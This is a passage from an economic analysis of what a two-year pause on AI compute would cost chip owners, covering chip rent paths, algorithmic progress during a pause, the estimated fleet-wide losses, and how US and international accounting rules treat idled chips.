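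| Years since pause began | No pause | Idle-only pause | Production halt | Full freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Off | Off | Off |
| 1 | 75 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 (restart) | 56 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 56 | 75 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 56 |
| 5 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 42 |

After an idle-only pause, the chip restarts at a rent of 56, the same rent it would have reached by then without the pause. Its owner has lost the two best remaining years of rent and recovers none of it later. The loss of value isn't visible during the pause because nobody is renting chips, but two years' output of newer chips will be available when the pause ends.

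Manufacturers might make fewer chips than usual, however, because few customers would want to pay for chips they can't switch on. An AI company might still order some to be ready for the restart, especially if it knew the date. If nobody knew when the pause would end, orders would probably collapse. An idle-only pause would then come close to a production halt, even though production was still legal.

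The value of old chips also depends on the supply of power. An owner with no spare power would restart the newest chips first and might never restart the old ones. But if companies kept building data centers and power plants during the pause, owners might have enough space and power to run both. In the earlier comparison with a B200, having spare power lowered the minimum rent at which an H100 was worth running from $2.64 an hour to $0.50. A pause could keep some old chips in use for longer by easing the power shortage, even if newer chips reduced their rents.

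When production restarts after a halt, the chip's rent is at 100 because no better chips have reached the market. The rent then falls by 44% a year instead of 25%, and is back on its original path two years after the restart. Factories would have no reason to make the designs they had skipped, so they would go straight to the latest. With a new generation every year, the first chips to arrive after a two-year halt could be two generations ahead of the best already in use.

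How fast rents fell would depend on how fast the factories recovered. Makers of memory and processors might have moved their capacity to phones and PCs during the halt, and would need time to move it back. If catching up took four years instead of two, the rent would fall by about 35% a year. Some new supply would arrive immediately, though, because owners always have some chips they have bought but not yet installed.

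Customers would also expect the better chips. Few would sign a three-year contract at a rent of 100 if they thought the market rent would be 56 a year later. Long-term rents and resale prices would therefore start falling before short-term rents did, and a chip would be worth less at the restart than someone would estimate from its current rent.

A full freeze delays the whole path of rents by two years. The owner collects the same rents as without the pause, so the main loss comes from receiving them later.

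A real freeze would probably stop less progress than this. Manufacturers would keep improving their processes for phones and ordinary computers, and AI chips could use those improvements after the restart. Design work is also hard to police, because engineers can do much of it on ordinary computers. If some of it continued, rents would fall faster after the restart than in the last column of the table, though probably not as fast as after a production halt.

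### Algorithmic progress during a pause

Switching off chips doesn't stop people from finding better algorithms. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power.

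A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs few chips by the industry's standards. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 8,000 H100s could finish the run in a year. Nvidia's data-center revenue in one recent quarter could buy about 2.7 million chips at $40,000 each. Even if a pause switched off 99% of the world's chips, the rest could train such a model, if the rules allowed it.

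Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast algorithms improve. They combine the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and relate it to training compute:

C = k log F + b

F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. If training compute were held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the rate of 0.55 units a year for the frontier as a whole.

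The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how far a pause would set AI back. Ho and colleagues' average value of k is 0.168, so a training run with 90% less compute produces a model about 0.39 units weaker. Algorithms improving at their usual pace would make up that loss in about 16 months. Making up the loss from a 99% cut would take about two years and seven months, longer than the two-year maximum in Buterin's proposal.

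These estimates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure k in only three families of models, all made by Meta, and the resulting rates of algorithmic progress range from none to fiftyfold a year.

Algorithms would also improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. The table applies this formula to a two-year pause with the same amount of labor. It assumes that better algorithms normally triple the work each chip can do every year, based on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that they make AI output about three times cheaper each year.

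| Research compute still running | Pace of software progress | Increase in work per chip over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9× |
| 10% | 35% | 2.2× |
| 1% | 13% | 1.3× |

The formula may not hold for cuts this deep. The table probably overstates progress during a pause, because AI systems now do some of the research and most of them would be off too. McCandlish expects AI's growing role in research to speed up progress even without much larger training runs, but a pause that switched off the chips would interrupt that speedup.

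Some improvements are also hard to find in small experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design called mixture of experts improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run, but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Researchers with few chips might overlook an idea like that, or find it and get little benefit until the restart. Davidson thinks this effect is small in normal times, partly because companies probably measure their progress every few months. They couldn't do so at full scale during a pause.

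*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a pacing proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. They would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would cover progress from better algorithms as well as from more chips. Since existing chips could keep running, the limits would affect chip rents mainly by changing the demand for chips.

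### What better software would do to rents

As long as customers can easily get new chips, better software has little effect on an old chip's rent. After a production halt or a full freeze, they couldn't get new chips at first, and the number of chips in use would be roughly fixed. The rent would then depend on how much more AI work customers wanted as it became cheaper. A simple model is:

R = q × (D / (K × q))^(1/ε)

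R is the rent, q is the work each chip does in an hour, K is the number of chips running and D is the level of demand. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which customers increase their use of AI when its price falls by 1%.

Suppose software doubles the work that each chip does. If ε is 2, rents rise by 41%. If ε is 1, they stay the same, because the price of the work falls by half. If ε is 0.5, customers have little use for the extra work, so the price of the work falls by three quarters and rents fall by half.

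Recent growth suggests that demand is elastic (ε is above 1). Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many AI models. Its volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of AI output, adjusted for quality, fell by 71% a year. Over the whole period, volume grew almost 14,000-fold and the price fell about 27-fold. If the lower price explained all of the growth, ε would be about 2.9. The true value must be lower, because the marketplace also became more popular and people found new uses for AI.

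Better models have also increased demand for chips by leading customers to spend more on each task. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are getting larger and do more reasoning before they answer. A pause that prevented new models would probably stop most of this growth in demand, so software progress might raise rents by less during a pause than it does now.

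In a full freeze, programmers could also concentrate on existing chips, because there would be no next generation to prepare for.

### The chips still allowed to run

Buterin's proposal would leave between 1% and 10% of the world's compute running. If demand stayed the same, owners of the chips still running could charge far more rent. The table shows how many times higher rents would be under the same model.

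| Elasticity of demand | 10% of chips running | 1% of chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2× | 4.6× |
| 2 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× |

The larger numbers are unlikely. Long before rents rose a hundredfold, customers would use ordinary processors, hire people to do the work or go without. A threefold rise is easier to believe, because hyperscalers' list prices for an H100 are already roughly three times those of specialist providers, according to *AquiLLM* (2026).

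If rents tripled, the owner's profit would more than triple, because running costs would stay the same. Suppose an A100 rents for $1.20 an hour and costs $0.40 to run. If the rent rises to 3.2 times that, the profit goes from $0.80 to $3.44 an hour. Two years at the new rate would earn the owner more than eight years at the old one. The gain would end soon after the other chips were switched back on.

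Old chips could gain the most value. Buterin's switch would turn off every chip with the trusted component, leaving only consumer hardware and any older chips that governments had failed to control in another way. An A100 without the component could then earn money while a new Blackwell chip with it earned nothing.

A government could instead license some chips for approved uses, such as hospital care or safety research. Whether the chips' owners benefited would depend on the rules. If the government auctioned the licenses, it would collect most of the extra rent. If it limited the chips to users with small budgets, rents might hardly rise. Customers who had signed long contracts at fixed prices would keep the gain, and could resell their time on the chips if their contracts allowed it.

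High rents for permitted chips would also encourage evasion, because owners could earn more by secretly running forbidden ones. Strict enforcement would reduce the number of chips running, which would raise rents and increase the temptation further.

### Evidence from other markets

Bitcoin mining shows how much a machine's earnings can depend on other people's machines. The Bitcoin network pays miners a set amount of new bitcoin, which they share in proportion to their computing power. Apart from scheduled cuts in that amount, a working machine earns less bitcoin only because other miners have added machines or bought better ones.

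*Depreciation* describes Paul Butler's analysis of the output of bitcoin-mining machines of different ages. The first GPUs used for mining stopped producing after about 15 months, while recent machines, which use chips designed only for mining, kept producing for about four years. This is probably because later improvements were smaller and came more slowly than the early ones, although Butler's figures don't separate the effect of better machines from the effect of more machines.

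This supports the idea that a chip keeps its earning power for longer when competing chips improve more slowly. It also shows why an idle-only pause wouldn't help. A miner who switched off one machine for two years while everyone else upgraded would restart it with a much smaller share of the bitcoin, but the share would be unchanged if all miners had switched off and bought nothing new in that time.

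The comparison with bitcoin mining has limits. Butler measured bitcoin produced, not profit, so the figures overstate how long a machine was worth running. The amount of bitcoin on offer also doesn't depend on what customers want, so mining provides no evidence about how demand for AI would change during a pause. Owners can move an old AI chip to easier work, whereas a mining machine can do only one job.

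In 2026, a shortage of new AI chips, similar to a mild production halt, raised H100 rents. Better chips were on sale throughout, so rents depended on how many chips people could buy rather than on which designs existed. This is good evidence that rents could hold up after a production halt until factories caught up.

During the 2026 shortage, unlike in a pause, the old chips were running and customers were finding more uses for them. An AI company that went two years without most of its computing power might lose its customers or go bankrupt, and its customers might return to older ways of working. But demand could also jump at the restart, as people returned to projects they had put off. Rents would therefore probably be less predictable after a pause than they are now, whatever happened to chip production.

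### Why models lose value faster than chips

AI models are a more extreme example of value lost to better competitors. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't wear out. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival developers take about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on how the calculation treats customers' loyalty to one developer.

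A model loses value fastest on tasks where quality matters most. For programming, a leading model's share of use halves in about nine weeks, while for translation it hardly falls in the first year. Developers rarely cut an old model's price, even as its customers leave.

It would be a mistake to estimate a chip's life from a model's short one, because chips are scarce. A developer can run as many copies of a new model as it has chips for, so customers have little reason to stay with the old one. But customers can't all move to a new chip at once, because manufacturers have to make each one. The old chips therefore stay in use at a lower rent, and in a shortage the rent may not fall at all.

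Market growth can also offset the revenue that a product loses to obsolescence. The median leading model in Zhang and colleagues' data lost about 91% of its market share in a year, but its revenue fell by only 8% because spending on the marketplace grew about twelvefold. That marketplace grew unusually fast. If it had grown only as fast as the revenue of the largest AI developers, the same model's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%. Growing demand has similarly protected the owners of old chips, and a pause would interrupt that growth.

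A pause in new models would preserve much of the value of existing ones, but only if it covered all developers, including those of open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the case where all developers of proprietary models stop improving them. Each model would still lose market share in proportion to the open-weight alternative's share and how fast that alternative improved.

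Suppose open-weight models held a fifth of the market and improved by one standard deviation of capability a year, close to the recent pace. Based on Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how strongly customers respond to capability, a proprietary model would at first lose share at a rate of about 42% a year. If all its rivals kept improving at that speed, it would lose more than 90%.

A partial freeze on chips would fail in a similar way. If Nvidia, AMD and Google stopped designing and making chips but Huawei didn't, Huawei's newer chips would reduce the rents of everyone else's. This would happen slowly at first, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and many customers couldn't or wouldn't buy them. The longer the freeze lasted, the more an old H100's value at the end would depend on those limits.

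## How much value would a pause destroy?

A two-year pause would cost the owners of the world's AI chips roughly $300–550 billion if manufacturers kept making better chips, and $80–150 billion if chip production and design stopped too. Of all the kinds of pause, a full freeze like this would cost owners the least, but it would probably cost everyone else the most.

### A worked example

A hypothetical chip costs $40,000 and earns a net rent of $16,000 in its first year. The rent then falls by 25% a year, to $12,000, $9,000, $6,750, $5,060 and finally $3,800 in the sixth year, after which the owner retires the chip. At a discount rate of 10%, the six rents are worth $41,100 on the day of purchase, so the chip is a slightly profitable investment.

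After one year the owner has collected $16,000, and the five remaining rents are worth $29,200. The table shows what happens to them if a two-year pause begins then. For the production halt, factories are again assumed to need two years after the restart to catch up. Figures are rounded.

| Year after pause begins | No pause | Idle-only pause | Production halt | Full freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
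| 1 | $12,000 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | $9,000 | Off | Off | Off |
| 3 | $6,750 | $6,750 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 4 | $5,060 | $5,060 | $6,750 | $9,000 |
| 5 | $3,800 | $3,800 | $3,800 | $6,750 |
| 6 | – | – | – | $5,060 |
| 7 | – | – | – | $3,800 |
| Value when pause begins | $29,200 | $10,900 | $16,000 | $24,200 |
| Loss | – | $18,300 (63%) | $13,300 (45%) | $5,100 (17%) |

In the idle-only pause, the owner never collects the $12,000 and the $9,000, which are together worth $18,300 when the pause begins.

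In the full freeze, the owner loses only by collecting the five rents two years late. For a freeze of T years and a discount rate of r, the share of value lost is:

1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

At a 10% discount rate, a two-year freeze destroys 17% of a chip's value, however fast the chip's rent normally falls. The loss is 9% at a discount rate of 5%, and 24% at 15%. A neocloud that borrows at high interest rates therefore loses a larger share than a company like Alphabet, which can borrow cheaply.

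An idle-only pause costs $10,900 if it lasts one year and $7,400 more if it lasts two. The second year costs less because the chip's best remaining year comes first. A one-year freeze costs $2,700.

These figures leave out the cost of looking after idle machines, which is small by comparison. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. About $0.6 billion of the running cost is for power, based on the electricity price and usage in Epoch AI's cost model, and a pause would save that money. If the owner kept paying the rest, two idle years would cost less than 2% of what the data center cost to build.

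### Does it matter who is right about chip lives?

The example assumes that rents fall by 25% a year. The next table also includes declines of 15%, which is closer to the chip owners' view, and 40%, which is closer to the critics'. In each case, the first year's rent is set so that the chip is worth $41,100 when new. Otherwise a chip whose rents fell faster would also be worth less when new, and the comparison would mix the two effects.

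| Age when pause begins | Yearly fall in rent | Remaining value | Loss, idle-only pause | Loss, full freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 15% | $32,200 | $17,900 (56%) | $5,600 (17%) |
| One year | 25% | $29,200 | $18,300 (63%) | $5,100 (17%) |
| One year | 40% | $24,100 | $17,800 (74%) | $4,200 (17%) |
| Three years | 15% | $17,300 | $12,900 (75%) | $3,000 (17%) |
| Three years | 25% | $13,200 | $10,300 (78%) | $2,300 (17%) |
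| Three years | 40% | $7,600 | $6,400 (84%) | $1,300 (17%) |

For a one-year-old chip, the idle-only loss is about $18,000 at all three rates, because the second and third years, which the pause takes away, bring in about the same amount in each case. A chip whose rent falls faster earns more in its first year, before the pause begins, and less after its third, so the same $18,000 is a larger share of its remaining value. Different assumptions about economic life therefore change the share lost far more than the dollars lost.

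For a three-year-old chip, however, faster depreciation reduces the dollar loss from a pause. The share of value lost is between 75% and 84% in every case, but the dollar loss is twice as large at a depreciation rate of 15% as at 40%. If chips lose value as fast as the critics believe, a three-year-old chip has little value left for a pause to destroy.

The loss changes if chips stop earning abruptly instead of fading. Suppose the rent falls by 25% a year but the chip becomes worthless after exactly three years. If the chip is still worth $41,100 when new, a two-year idle-only pause that starts after one year destroys all of its remaining value of $24,200, about a third more than in the main example. A pause that starts after three years costs the owner nothing.

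### The installed fleet

The chips in use today are mostly new, so the one-year-old chip is the better guide to the whole fleet. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide spending on AI servers and storage, nearly all of it on servers, at $153 billion in 2024 and $318 billion in 2025, and forecasts $497 billion for 2026. Its growth rate for 2024 implies about $74 billion in 2023. If the forecast is right, almost half of the equipment bought since the start of 2023, measured by spending, will be less than a year old at the end of 2026.

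Earlier purchases are too small to matter much. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales add up to about $10 billion for 2022, $32 billion for 2023 and $108 billion for 2024. These are lower than IDC's figures partly because they cover only the chips, not the servers around them.

The fleet estimate applies the rents from the example to the chips bought each year. It treats chips bought in 2026 as half a year old on average, chips bought in 2025 as one and a half years old, and so on. Two of its inputs are especially uncertain.

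- **Purchases in 2026.** The earlier estimate for the largest owners was $240–475 billion a year. If their share of spending matches the hyperscalers' 71% share of the world's AI compute, the world total is $340–670 billion, with IDC's forecast near the middle.
- **The AI share.** IDC includes some equipment without AI accelerators, which a pause might leave running, but doesn't give the amount. The low estimate assumes that 80% of the spending is on servers with AI chips, the middle one 90% and the high one 100%.

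| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases in 2026 | $340bn | $497bn | $670bn |
| AI share of all purchases | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Average age, weighted by cost | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |
| Value when pause begins | $460bn | $640bn | $870bn |
| Loss, two-year idle-only pause | $300bn | $410bn | $550bn |
| Loss, two-year production halt | $210bn | $290bn | $390bn |
| Loss, two-year full freeze | $80bn | $110bn | $150bn |

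The dispute over chip lives hardly affects the total loss from an idle-only pause. With the middle inputs, the loss is between $400 billion and $410 billion whether rents fall by 15%, 25% or 40% a year. If every chip became worthless after exactly three years, the loss would be about $460 billion.

Current rents matter much more. The example chip earns 40% of its price in its first year, but at the September 2026 rent of $6.75 an hour, a B200 rented out all year would earn about 70% of its $75,000 price after running costs. If every chip earned that much, and rents then fell by 25% a year, the middle estimate for an idle-only pause would rise to over $700 billion. Many chips earn less because their owners signed contracts when rents were lower, and the shortage may not last. Even so, the true loss is more likely to be above the middle estimate than below it.

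The estimate also covers only servers. Epoch AI estimates that each $30 billion of hardware in a large AI data center comes with about $14 billion of buildings, land, cooling and power equipment. These don't become obsolete when a better chip comes out, so their owners would lose mainly from the delay. At that ratio, including them would add roughly $75 billion to the cost of each of the three kinds of pause.

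Company accounts can't narrow the range much, because they don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $203.7 billion of technical infrastructure at cost, of which about 60%, or $122 billion, was servers and network equipment, according to edgar.tools (2026). Meta had $98.0 billion of servers and network assets, up from $68.4 billion a year earlier, and another $50.5 billion of construction in progress, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026).

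The accounts do show how quickly the fleet is growing. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet must spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan for the year. If about 65% of that goes on servers and networking equipment, as in the third quarter, Alphabet will spend more than a third of what it had paid for all the servers and networking equipment in use at the end of 2025.

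A later pause would therefore cost more. IDC expects annual spending to reach $1.08 trillion in 2029. If spending grows at a steady rate until then, a two-year idle-only pause starting at the end of 2029 would cost owners about 2.8 times as much as one starting now.

A narrower pause would cost less. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A ban on those three companies' work would idle at most a quarter of global capacity, and the owners could rent many of the chips to someone else.

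Buterin's proposal would leave some chips running at higher rents. If a tenth of them stayed on and their rents roughly tripled, as they would with an elasticity of demand of 2, those chips would bring in about 32% of what the whole fleet earned before. For owners as a group, that reduces the middle estimate of the loss from an idle-only pause from $410 billion to about $280 billion, although most of them would get none of the gain.

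### Counting the same money twice

In estimating the cost of a pause, adding the depreciation on idle chips to the revenue their owners lose would count the same loss twice, because a chip is worth only the rent it will earn.

In the worked example, an idle-only pause costs $18,300 in lost rents. The chip's value falls by the same amount, from $29,200 to $10,900. Adding the two figures to get $36,600 would count the same loss twice.

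Adding accounting depreciation to the lost rent also gives an impossible answer. On a six-year schedule, the owner records $13,300 of depreciation during the two idle years. With the $18,300 of lost rent, the total is $31,600, more than the chip was worth when the pause began.

An estimate that starts from lost profit should include depreciation. Without the pause, the chip would have earned $12,000 in rent in the first of the two years, and its owner would have reported a profit of $5,300 after subtracting $6,700 of depreciation. Adding the depreciation back to the lost profit gives the lost rent of $12,000.

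The same mistake is possible further along the supply chain. A user pays an AI company, the AI company pays a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company pays Nvidia for chips. If a pause stops all of these payments, adding them together counts part of the user's money three times. A sound estimate either takes the value of the final service and subtracts the costs the pause saves, or adds up what each company keeps after paying its suppliers.

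Estimates of a pause's cost can also mislead if they are based on the full yearly cost of a data center. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Most of the yearly cost is the purchase price spread over the equipment's life, including a return on the money invested. Doubling it would not give the cost of a two-year pause, because most of the money has already been spent, whether or not the chips run.

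### The owners' loss and society's loss

The cost of a pause to a company depends on the future rents from its chip, not on the $40,000 it paid for the chip. That money is spent whether or not there is a pause. If the company had paid $20,000 or $80,000 for the same chip, a pause would cost it exactly as much.

Much of the price of AI chips was not a cost to society. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $22 billion in 2024. Its sales estimates imply that customers paid roughly $100 billion for those chips. Some of the difference paid for design work and software, but a large part was profit, which moved money from buyers to the chip companies without using up labor or materials.

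In a pause, society loses the work the chips would have done. The owners' lost rent measures only part of this loss, since many users would have paid more than they were charged. In the demand model used earlier, users get an extra benefit equal to their spending divided by (ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of demand. If ε is 2, users get an extra dollar of benefit for each dollar they pay, so society's loss would be about twice the owners' loss. If ε is 3, it would be about one and a half times the owners' loss. These multiples are rough, because nobody knows what users would pay if almost all the chips were off.

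Some of the AI work that a pause prevented would also have done harm, and reducing that harm is the reason for pausing. Chip rents don't measure the harm, so even a perfect estimate of the owners' loss couldn't show whether a pause was worthwhile.

Some private losses are not social losses. If one company's chip is idle and its customer moves to a chip that is still allowed to run, the first chip's owner loses rental income and the second's gains some. Society loses only if the second chip does the work less well or if doing it there displaces other work. The higher rents on permitted chips during a pause also transfer money from users to owners.

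Contracts also move losses between companies without changing the total. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031. Whether Alphabet would still have to pay for all of them during a pause would depend on the terms of each contract, including whether it excuses the parties when a government forbids them to perform it.

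An expected pause can affect future chip purchases, even though the purchase price of existing chips isn't a cost of pausing. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance of a two-year idle-only pause starting one year after purchase. The expected loss on the example chip is about $3,300, or 8% of its price, which is more than the buyer's expected profit. The buyer would need a lower price or a higher rent to go ahead. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is about $330. Buterin's view that merely being able to pause does little harm is therefore reasonable as long as investors think a pause is unlikely.

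### What would a freeze cost chip makers and users?

A full freeze preserves $13,300 more of the example chip's value than an idle-only pause does. About $8,500 of this comes from customers paying more to rent the same chip. In the first year after the restart, they pay $12,000 for work that would have cost $6,750 if newer chips had been available. The other $4,800 comes from the owner being able to rent out the chip for two extra years because its replacements are late.

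The freeze protects chip owners mainly by withholding better chips from their customers. Users lose two years of work from existing chips in either kind of pause. After an idle-only pause, they restart with the better and cheaper chips made during those two years, but after a freeze they restart with the chips they had before. They then stay about two years behind for as long as progress continues at its old pace.

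Under the middle estimates, a full freeze would leave the owners of the whole fleet about $300 billion better off than an idle-only pause. Chip makers could lose more than that. NVIDIA reported operating income of $77.5 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. If its data-center sales earn the same margin, they bring in about $80 billion of gross profit a quarter, or $640 billion over two years.

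Nvidia would still sell many of those chips after the freeze. But if it then sold only as many each year as it would have without the freeze, it would never make up the two years of lost sales. The comparison with an idle-only pause still overstates the extra harm, because Nvidia's orders would probably fall during that pause too.

Nvidia's suppliers would share the loss. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, and are more than 13 times its cost of sales for the latest quarter. In a freeze, either Nvidia would pay for parts and factory capacity it couldn't use, or its suppliers would have to find other buyers.

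Some suppliers of AI chip components and services could find other work more easily than others. Memory accounts for 63% of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI, and its makers could shift some of their capacity to phones and PCs. Buyers of those devices would benefit from cheaper memory, which would offset part of society's loss. Factories that package AI chips have fewer alternatives. Some engineers might also not return after two years on other work.

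## How do accounting rules treat chips that are switched off?

Owners must keep depreciating chips that are switched off, and may also have to write them down when a pause begins. For the one-year-old example chip from the previous section, US rules would require a write-down of about $22,400 in an idle-only pause and probably none in a full freeze.

The hyperscalers and CoreWeave follow US accounting rules, which cover property and equipment in ASC 360. Most other countries use international standards, which cover depreciation in IAS 16 and impairment in IAS 36. Idle equipment depreciates in much the same way under both systems, but their impairment tests can produce different results for the same chip.

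### Depreciation continues

Under ASC 360, a company must not account for a temporarily idled asset "as if abandoned", according to the accounting firm EY's guide *Impairment or disposal of long-lived assets* (2023). A company that temporarily idles a chip keeps to its depreciation schedule, whereas one that abandons a chip has to reduce its book value to scrap value by the day it stops using it.

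PwC, another large accounting firm, explains that depreciation stops when a company disposes of an asset, classifies it as held for sale or has fully depreciated it, but generally not when the asset is temporarily idle. The international standard, the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment*, has the same rule that depreciation "does not cease when the asset becomes idle".

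IFRS Community's *Depreciation and Amortisation of Property, Plant and Equipment and Intangible Assets* explains that the yearly charge reflects what an asset loses while the company holds it, whether or not the asset runs. This describes an idle-only pause well, because newer chips keep making the old ones obsolete, but it describes a full freeze badly, because the chips' best years are still ahead when the freeze ends.

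Investors might not learn how many chips were switched off. International rules encourage companies to disclose how much of their equipment is temporarily idle but don't require it, according to IAS Plus' *IAS 16 — Disclosure of idle assets and construction in progress*.

### Lengthening the chip's life

An owner can reduce the yearly depreciation charge if it now expects to use the chip until a later date. PwC notes that owners may need to reassess the useful life of equipment that is idle for more than a short period. IAS 16 requires companies to review useful lives at least once a year in any case.

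Suppose a two-year freeze begins when the example chip is one year old. The chip has a book value of $33,333 and five years left on its six-year schedule. If the owner expects to retire the chip two years later than planned, the owner can spread the $33,333 over seven years instead of five, which cuts the yearly charge from $6,667 to $4,762.

The table compares this with three alternatives. In the third column, the owner waits until the restart to lengthen the chip's useful life. In the last column, the owner depreciates the chip by hours of use and runs it for the same number of hours each year after the restart.

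| Year after freeze begins | Life unchanged | Life lengthened at start | Life lengthened at restart | Depreciation by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (off) | $6,667 | $4,762 | $6,667 | $0 |
| 2 (off) | $6,667 | $4,762 | $6,667 | $0 |
| 3 | $6,667 | $4,762 | $4,000 | $6,667 |
| 4 | $6,667 | $4,762 | $4,000 | $6,667 |
| 5 | $6,667 | $4,762 | $4,000 | $6,667 |
| 6 | $0 | $4,762 | $4,000 | $6,667 |
| 7 | $0 | $4,762 | $4,000 | $6,667 |

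Each column adds up to $33,333, so the choice affects only which years bear the cost.

A longer useful life is easy to justify in a full freeze but hard in an idle-only pause, because newer chips keep arriving and the owner will still want to retire the old chip at about the same date. The two idle years then come out of the chip's working life. To justify a longer life, the owner would also need some idea of how long the pause will last. If governments renewed it every three months, an auditor might reasonably ask why the company had added two years to the chip's life.

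Some owners might have to shorten the chip's useful life instead. An owner with no spare power might decide never to turn a three-year-old chip back on, because newer chips will replace it at the restart. The owner would then be abandoning a chip with a book value of $20,000. If the scrap value is $2,000, the owner has to charge the other $18,000 immediately, because the chip is already off. An owner who planned to restart the same chip would keep charging $6,667 a year, unless the chip failed an impairment test.

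### Depreciation by use

A company can also depreciate a machine by the amount of work it does. If the company expects a $40,000 chip to run for 40,000 hours, it can charge $1 for each hour the chip runs. Under IAS 16, this charge can be zero while the chip produces nothing.

None of the hyperscalers depreciates its servers by hours of use, and a company would need a good argument for adopting that method because of a pause. The method has to match how the owner uses up the asset's benefits. A chip loses most of its value to newer chips rather than to wear, so charging by the hour would suit a full freeze but would record no depreciation during an idle-only pause, when the real loss is largest. Owners that follow international rules also couldn't set depreciation in proportion to the chip's revenue, because IAS 16 prohibits it.

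### Putting the chips up for sale

Depreciation also stops if the owner classifies the chips as held for sale. EY lists the conditions for this, which include a committed plan to sell, an active search for a buyer, a reasonable asking price and a sale that will probably go through within a year. Few owners could show that a sale was probable while nobody was allowed to run the chips.

Avoiding the depreciation charge this way would also be costly. Deloitte's *Overview of the Accounting and Reporting for Long-Lived Assets and Discontinued Operations* explains that the owner has to compare the chip's book value directly with what it would sell for, minus selling costs, and record any shortfall as a loss. In a full freeze, the example chip is worth about $24,200, so its owner would take a loss of at least $9,100 to avoid a charge of $6,667 a year.

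### Chips that are not yet in service

Depreciation begins when a chip is ready for its intended use, even if the owner has no work for it yet. A chip that passed its final tests the day before a pause would therefore start to depreciate, but one still in its box would not.

The rules are less clear about a chip that the owner finishes installing during the pause. PwC gives the example of machinery for making a new drug. If the US Food and Drug Administration has to approve the drug before the company can make it for sale, depreciation generally doesn't begin until it does. But a company that is only waiting for a customer's routine quality check has to begin depreciation at once.

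A chip that nobody can legally run seems closer to the drug machinery. If accountants agreed, a chip installed a week before a two-year pause began would have $13,333 of depreciation charged by the restart, while an identical chip installed a week after it began would have none. Owners would then have a reason to describe a half-finished data center as further from completion than it was. Buterin's weekly signatures would complicate this, because a permission that normally arrives every week looks routine.

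Impairment rules apply even to a chip that is still in its box. Suppose an owner has just paid $40,000 for a chip, and an idle-only pause keeps it off for two years. If the owner still retires it six years after purchase, it will bring in $24,600, so it fails the test described below and its book value falls to about $16,700. In a full freeze, it will bring in $52,600 and pass easily.

### What triggers an impairment test

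Under US rules, companies test assets such as chips for impairment when something happens that suggests a problem, rather than every year. EY quotes the official examples, which include a large fall in the asset's market price, a big change for the worse in how the company uses it, and an adverse change in the law or action by a regulator.

A government order to switch off chips would meet at least two of these conditions on its first day. The owner would then have to run the test, but would not necessarily have to record a loss.

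The date of the order affects when the write-downs appear, because a company tests its assets on the conditions that existed at the end of the accounting period. If a government announced a pause on 10 January, a company preparing its accounts for the year to 31 December would leave the pause out of its December estimates, but would probably have to tell investors about it. The write-downs would appear in the next quarter's results.

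### The US test

The test has two stages. First, the owner adds up the cash it expects from using the chip and eventually disposing of it, without discounting later years. If the total is at least as large as the book value, the owner may not write the chip down. If the total is smaller, the owner moves to the second stage and writes the chip down to its fair value, which is what a buyer would pay for it in an orderly sale. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US rules, kept both stages from an earlier standard in its *Accounting for the Impairment or Disposal of Long-Lived Assets* (2001).

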